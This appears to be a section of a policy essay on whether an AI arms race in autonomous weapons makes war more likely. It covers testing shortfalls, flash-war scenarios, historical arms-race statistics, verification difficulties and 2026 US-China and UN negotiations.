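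Armed forces also neglect testing when nobody is racing. Between the world wars, the US Navy hardly ever fired its new Mark 14 torpedo with a live warhead, largely to save money. Once the United States was at war, submarine crews found that the torpedoes ran too deep and often failed to explode.

Autonomous weapons need a lot of testing. Suppose an army wants to be 95% sure that a drone attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 missions. Testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake. If they stop after 300, they can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 100. Each software update may change how the drone behaves, so they have to repeat at least some of the trials. An army in a hurry will be tempted to skip the repeats, especially if the first few hundred trials went well.

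In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to cut its staff by about half. He said some of its work was redundant and slowed the fielding of weapons. The cut probably makes faults easier to miss, but it is weak evidence that officials acted out of fear of China, because they like to save time and money even without a rival.

There is better evidence that politicians use talk of a race to argue against safety rules for civilian AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". For example, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned Congress that the United States would otherwise lose to China. But Congress did not enact the ban, so the argument does not always work.

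Abiri also argues that the sacrifice isn't worth making because a lead in AI doesn't last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures cover commercial AI. He supports his claim that deregulation leaves every country less secure mostly with argument, and the claim concerns civilian rules. Deregulation could still affect soldiers, because Hegseth wants the military to be using new commercial models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to find faults the companies missed.

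Armies have their own reasons to be careful, since a drone they can't control might attack their own side. Kempkey and colleagues consider whether wars push governments to field AI that they can't fully control, and call the idea "plausible but highly conditional". Whether this happens depends on how much speed or capability an army would have to give up for a safer system. They don't measure this tradeoff.

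### Flash war

Even well-tested weapons might react badly to each other. Scharre calls the possible result a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on American stock markets on 6 May 2010.

According to the official investigation, an investment company had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the stock market. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster still. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The Dow Jones index was at one point down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, but it recovered most of the loss that afternoon.

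A military version might go like this:

1. Two rival navies let their drones return fire without asking anyone, because a drone that waits for permission is likely to be destroyed.
2. One drone mistakes another's sharp turn for the start of an attack and fires.
3. The other side's drones fire back, as their rules require, and alert the ships and drones nearby.
4. Those join in. Neither navy knows the other's rules, so each response looks like a deliberate escalation.
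5. By the time officers understand what is happening, both sides have lost ships, and their leaders must decide whether to believe that it was an accident.

Scharre himself points out that war would be worse in one way, because two navies have no authority above them to impose a pause, and a sinking can't be reversed. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

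Weapons also differ from trading programs in ways that make a flash war less likely. An order to sell arrives in a fraction of a second, but a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes 15 minutes to cover 50 kilometres. A trading program can buy and sell the same contract all day, while an exploding drone can be used only once and a ship eventually runs out of missiles. American and Chinese weapons also come close to each other in only a few places, such as the South China Sea. Cyberattacks are much more like automated trading, because they arrive almost instantly and attackers can repeat them. Autonomous drones and missiles could probably start a short, destructive skirmish on their own, but people would still have to decide to turn it into a war.

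Leaders sometimes decide against retaliation. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off airstrikes at the last moment and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If governments find it easier to forgive the loss of machines, replacing pilots with software could make some incidents less dangerous. But governments may also take more risks with aircraft that have nobody on board.

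Leaders need time to make such decisions. Kempkey and colleagues report that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and that people had to assess each one. They also note that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts, in which the superpowers backed opposing sides, led to a direct war between the two. In their view, the danger was high throughout, and the superpowers avoided war partly because they had hours to decide and knew how to contact each other.

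The Cold War record makes it unlikely that each proxy conflict carried a very high risk of superpower war, but it doesn't show whether the risk was small or zero. If there were 50 proxy conflicts and each had a 2% chance of starting a superpower war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would be about 36%. With a 10% risk each time, it would be about 0.5%.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that shorter decision times would lead governments to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have promised to keep people in control of that decision, but the paper questions whether every nuclear power would. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. The system is evidence that a frightened government may do this, but the paper presents no new data to support its argument that an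 AI race would lead others to do the same.

Nobody has observed a flash war between autonomous weapons. The closest thing to a test may be a wargame that RAND published in 2020, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game with imaginary weapons can show how such a crisis might begin, but not how likely it is.

### Reasons to strike first

A government may also start a war deliberately because it thinks waiting is more dangerous. This is the danger Jervis warned of with weapons that favour the attacker. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, notes that many earlier studies agree with this warning and also predict that ambitious states will attack more often, because such weapons make them likelier to win.

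An invented example shows how fear of an attack can lead a country to strike first. Suppose a country expects to lose 60 points if it strikes first, 100 if it waits and its rival strikes, and nothing if neither does. Striking first is the better choice only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60%. If a new weapon could destroy most of the enemy's drones on the ground, so that the country would lose only 20 points by striking first, the threshold falls to 20%. If good defences instead reduce the loss from being attacked from 100 points to 70, while striking first still means losing 60, the threshold rises to 86%. The rival is doing the same calculation, and each side has more reason to fear an attack if it thinks the other is close to its threshold.

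Autonomy could lower the threshold for war because a weakness in software may be both secret and temporary. A country that finds a way to blind its rival's drones has a reason to use it soon, since it will work only until the next update. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. These arguments are plausible, but neither is based on an actual case.

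The paper also considers preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage later. Its concern is superintelligence, which some people think could let one country dominate the world. It gives several reasons for doubt:

- Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.
- An attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme.
- It is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

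Against this, it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The argument is much weaker for autonomous weapons alone, because few people expect a drone swarm to give anyone lasting control of the world.

### Whether drones favour the defender

Kempkey and colleagues take seriously the objection that a race to build drones could make war less likely if drones mainly help defenders. In Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have inflicted ruinous losses on massed attacks with armoured vehicles. A government that sees this may be less tempted to invade its neighbour and less afraid of being invaded.

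This evidence comes from real fighting, but mainly concerns armies trying to advance across open ground. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia in trucks to hit strategic bombers parked at air bases. Drones can therefore help both a defender on the front line and an attacker making a surprise strike on parked aircraft. They might help Taiwan against an invasion fleet, but American commanders in the Pacific worry about drone attacks on their own airfields.

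The balance may also change as both sides build more. In a 2019 article, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that extra investment by both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a coast has 50 places where drones could get through, and each takes one unit of interceptors to guard. If both sides have 20 units, the attacker can choose among 30 unguarded places. If both have 60, every place is guarded. On these assumptions, a race is more dangerous early on than later.

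In a model by Fearon, two equally matched states either build up arms until neither could gain enough from a sudden attack to justify one, or fight at the outset because reaching that point would cost too much. Peace is more likely if technology favours defence and the states want territory less. If the two states differ enough, for example in wealth or ambition, an arms race can end in peace or war. The United States, China and Russia are closer to this unequal case.

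Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, thinks AI weapons could prevent war, as many people believe nuclear weapons have. He sells such weapons, so he has an interest in the claim, but it follows the familiar logic of deterrence, in which neither side attacks if both expect to be destroyed.

Nuclear deterrence works, to the extent it does, because both sides know that some missiles would survive a first strike and that a few of them could destroy a city. Drones don't clearly meet any of these conditions. An attacker might destroy many of them on the ground, a defender can jam or shoot down others, and nobody can be sure how well the rest would work. The war between Russia and Ukraine shows that two countries can both have enormous numbers of drones and still be willing to fight. Because the invasion began before either side had so many, the war doesn't show that drones can't deter an attack.

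A more modest version of Luckey's claim is easier to defend. China might hesitate to invade Taiwan if thousands of drones could sink its ships on the way. The drones would deter China by making the invasion likely to fail, without any threat to destroy the country. Deterrence doesn't always work, though. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of 58 cases in which great powers had promised to defend an ally, and in 41% of them the promise failed to stop the adversary from escalating.

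### What followed earlier arms races

The best-known statistics on this subject come from Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, whose definition of an arms race Scharre borrowed. Wallace found that 23 of 28 disputes preceded by an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of 71 without one. He multiplied the rates at which the two countries' militaries were growing before each dispute, so the result was high only if both were growing quickly.

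Wallace's index multiplies two countries' rates of military growth, so a one-sided build-up can score higher than a mutual one. If one country's forces grow by 30% a year and the other's by 2%, the product is 60. If both grow by 7%, it is 49. Miller (2025), a political scientist who reviewed the debate in a lesson for his students, says the index would probably have counted some one-sided build-ups as arms races. He also criticizes Wallace for splitting the world wars into separate pairs of countries, which supplied most of Wallace's evidence. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was already under way. A single world war can therefore look like many separate cases in which an arms race led to war.

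Diehl (1983), in an article also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to repeat the analysis with a different index and coding. He found that 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race became wars, compared with 9 of 73 without one. A difference of that size would appear by chance about three times in ten. But with only 13 arms-race disputes, he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. She found a link between arms races and escalation to war every time, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars barely changed the results. In one test using Diehl's index, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars. If arms races had made no difference, the expected number would have been about six.

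All three studies began with disputes, so they couldn't count any that an arms race had prevented. If arms races stopped nine disputes out of ten from starting, but the remaining one usually became a war, the studies would make arms races look dangerous even if they prevented more wars than they caused. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) dealt with this by first identifying arms races among pairs of rivals from 1816 to 1993, then checking what followed. Both disputes and wars were more likely after an arms race, which is evidence against the idea that arms races usually deter.

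Miller followed their approach with newer data and counted a confrontation as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people. He warns that he is still adjusting his measure of build-ups, so his figures are provisional.

| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | about 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
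| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

Apart from Wallace's, these results are fairly similar. War was two or three times as likely after an arms race, but roughly three-quarters of the disputes that followed one still ended without war. Most wars also had no arms race before them, including 180 of the 200 in Miller's data.

### Arming because war is coming

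Rivals may arm because they already expect to fight. Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in 1998, for example, and Miller dates their build-up to about 1996. If their quarrel caused both the build-up and the war, they might have fought even without the build-up. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) finds that arms races are most likely when rivals disagree over something important, such as territory, and are uncertain about each other. Those conditions could also lead to war without an arms race.

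A made-up set of 1,000 disputes shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 200 are about territory and 30% of them become wars, whether or not there is an arms race. The other 800 are about smaller matters, and 5% of them become wars. Arms races come before half of the territorial disputes but only one in eight of the others. That gives 200 disputes with an arms race, of which 35 become wars, and 800 without one, of which 65 do. The rates are 17.5% and 8.1%, similar to the real figures, even though arms races have no effect in this example.

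Gibler and colleagues removed some of this problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals. They also used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute separately from its growth into a war. But two countries can be rivals for a century and be much closer to war in some years than in others. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked for research to show whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. It could be indirect if an arms race strengthens hardliners at home, who then refuse a compromise.

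An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues instead that arms races don't cause wars, and that in every war that followed a build-up, the real cause was the weakness of the country that was attacked. That is too sweeping, because a build-up that can deter an attack once it is complete can also encourage one while it is under way. Before the First World War, German generals feared that Russia's army would be too strong for them by 1917, and some wanted to fight before then. Russia was weak enough to attack in 1914, which fits the article's argument, but its build-up was also a reason not to wait.

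Kempkey and colleagues apply this research to military AI. They have good evidence that the war in Ukraine has sped up the technology's development and spread. One Ukrainian system, for instance, scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. It is less clear whether this makes a war between great powers more likely, and they call the added risk "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". They worry most about arms races between existing rivals, such as the United States and China, because earlier research found those to be the most dangerous.

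The old figures may not apply to autonomous weapons. Much of the data predates nuclear weapons, which give great powers a strong reason to avoid war. The studies are also based on large military build-ups, which a switch to autonomous targeting may not require.

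## Would a rival match restraint?

If arms races make war more likely, the United States, China and Russia could all gain by slowing down together, but each would have to trust the others to do the same. Positions differ most sharply on whether that trust is justified. If China and Russia would match American restraint, letting fear of a gap drive policy wastes a chance to avoid the race, but if they would cheat, restraint would let them get ahead.

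Rivals have matched restraint in some cases but not others. The Soviet Union kept making biological weapons after the United States gave them up. But in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts, without a treaty or inspections. Gorbachev had his own reasons to want those weapons locked up, because he had just survived a coup attempt and his country was falling apart, and neither the Chinese nor the Russian government is in that position today.

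### What an inspector could see

Suppose the United States and China agree that every attack drone must wait for a person to approve its target. An American inspector visits a Chinese base and finds 10,000 drones with cameras, chips and radios. The inspector would learn little from this hardware about whether the drones comply. A person could use the radio to approve a target, but the drone may not wait for approval. The camera and chip could be used to select targets, or they may be there only for navigation.

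Inspecting the drones' software would help. If 200 of the drones had forbidden targeting software and inspectors examined 100 at random, they would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 200. But if China removed that software before the visit and reinstalled it afterwards, the chance would be zero. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because missiles can't be copied the way software can.

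Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two American political scientists, argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. For example, an inspector who reads a drone's software might also learn how to fool the drone.

Still, a government doesn't need perfect verification. In the earlier invented example about matching rivals, the United States should build if the chance that its rival builds is above 25%. That threshold assumes that a country that holds back gets no useful warning. If the United States caught its rival early enough to build its own weapons, it would lose 40 points rather than 100. A 50% chance of catching the rival in time would raise the threshold to 40%, and an 80% chance would raise it to about 63%. Ferguson is probably right that no major power would open its best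 military AI to inspectors, but spies, defectors and captured drones also improve the chance of a warning.

### Agreements that need less checking

Diplomats and researchers have proposed several smaller steps. A rival could check most of them only in part.

| Measure | What a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on using autonomous weapons against people | Some attacks, from wreckage and captured drones | Who or what chose the target in most attacks |
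| Sealed records of who approved each attack | Whether anyone has edited a record | Weapons that keep no records |
| Advance notice of tests | Large flight tests | Tests in a simulator |
| A hotline for incidents | Whether anyone answers, and perhaps later whether the account was true | The truth at the time of the call |
| Human control over nuclear launch | Very little | Software inside the command system |

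Under a limit on use, investigators would examine attacks instead of arsenals. That works fairly well for chemical weapons, which leave traces in soil and blood, but an explosion looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information doesn't always establish how involved people were in an attack. The wreckage at Zaporizhzhia was unusually informative because it apparently had no antenna.

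Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed the sealed records in 2013. An army would record who approved each attack, then give an international body a short code computed from the record. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but it no longer matches if anyone alters the record. If investigators later questioned an attack, the army would have to produce the original.

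Advance notice of tests has a good precedent. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to tell each other before launching long-range missiles. Each also has satellites that can detect an unannounced launch, but a drone swarm over a remote test range is harder to spot.

A hotline is meant to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several experts' views on how one might work between the United States and China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that either government might call when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Both would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be to justify a call. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would quickly refer anything that affected nuclear command to the two leaders. A hotline works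 only if both sides answer it, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

The United States and China have already agreed on the last item in the table. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed on this narrow point even though China had stopped wider nuclear arms control talks with Washington earlier that year. But neither government can inspect the other's command system, and both probably gave up little, since neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine.

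### What the three powers have supported

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons since April 2018, though not a ban on developing them. Its position paper defines these weapons very narrowly. A weapon must be lethal, act without any human involvement throughout its task, be impossible to stop once it starts, attack indiscriminately, and learn to do more than people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon. Israel's Harpy falls outside the definition because it attacks only radars, and China could probably comply with the ban it supports while fielding every drone swarm its military has asked companies to build.

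The United States has preferred promises that aren't legally binding. In February 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to ask the secretary-general for a report on autonomous weapons. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. The vote didn't commit any country to a treaty, and American diplomats have continued to oppose one.

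The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among those that opposed this. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

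On 21 November, the delegates agreed on a compromise. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for at the UN in October.

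This is more than an agreement to keep talking, since the experts had already agreed on elements that such an instrument might contain. But it doesn't limit any weapon before 2028, and Russia or the United States can still block whatever the experts propose.

Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate outside this forum, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report. Governments did that with landmines, adopting a ban in 1997 that more than 160 countries have joined, though the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. Most members stayed, but those that left are the ones that would have to fight a rival that never accepted the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers could have the same weakness.

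### The talks between Washington and Beijing

*US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. He wanted the United States and China to discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, said at the same event that the two countries should lead in making the rules. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese perspective on what the two governments could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Unofficial exchanges like these can give officials ideas to use later, but they commit neither government.

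In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". A meeting was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

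Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the interview he put it differently, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

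Those two sentences describe very different agreements. The first would rule out autonomous weapons if "any military decisions" includes the choice of each target. The second would allow a general to order an invasion and send thousands of drones to pick their own targets, because a person launched the operation. It would rule out little except an AI starting a major operation by itself.

China's account is even vaguer. Its state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether the hotline is working or whether the dialogue met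 separately from the summit.

China did respond to an American approach, but on terms that required neither side to give up much. The Pentagon is still planning its Autonomous Warfare Command, and Bessent's second version would not stop it.

### Has talk of a race blocked agreement?

*Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China at a press conference where he also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term for AI. It also reports Bessent's insistence that the United States "must stay ahead". Race language evidently doesn't prevent leaders from reaching a loose understanding, but it might prevent a strict one, since an official who has promised to win will find it hard to defend inspections of American software.

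Beliefs about who is ahead may matter more than the language. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If Chan is right, a president who believed in a Terminator gap would be more reluctant to negotiate. But even with a confident president, Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

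The talks that have collapsed did so mainly for other reasons. China dropped its nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms transfers to Taiwan, and Washington broke off its own talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). American diplomats were already resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2018, long before the White House published its "Winning the AI Race" plan. Fear of rivals could still have contributed to that resistance, because Robert Work had been warning about other countries' Terminators since 2015.

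Rivals have agreed on real limits while still competing. In November 1985 Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles, although their governments were backing opposite sides in Afghanistan. A later treaty, New START, capped American and Russian deployed strategic nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026 (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The treaty stayed in force after Russia seized Crimea, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

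Five nuclear powers repeated the 1985 sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated it in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no steps to limit arsenals. So a shared declaration is weak evidence that a treaty will follow. In 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted a treaty, and their inspectors could watch missiles being destroyed.

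A government that can't tell whether its rival would match restraint could try a small step first. In 1962 Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed that one superpower announce a modest concession, carry it out, and make a larger one only if the other responded. The United States could, for example, keep armed drones a certain distance from Chinese warships for six months and watch whether China did the same. The limit would have to cover all armed drones, because the Chinese couldn't see which ones were autonomous. If China did the same, that would be encouraging, but a rival might match a small concession in the hope of a larger one that it didn't intend to match.
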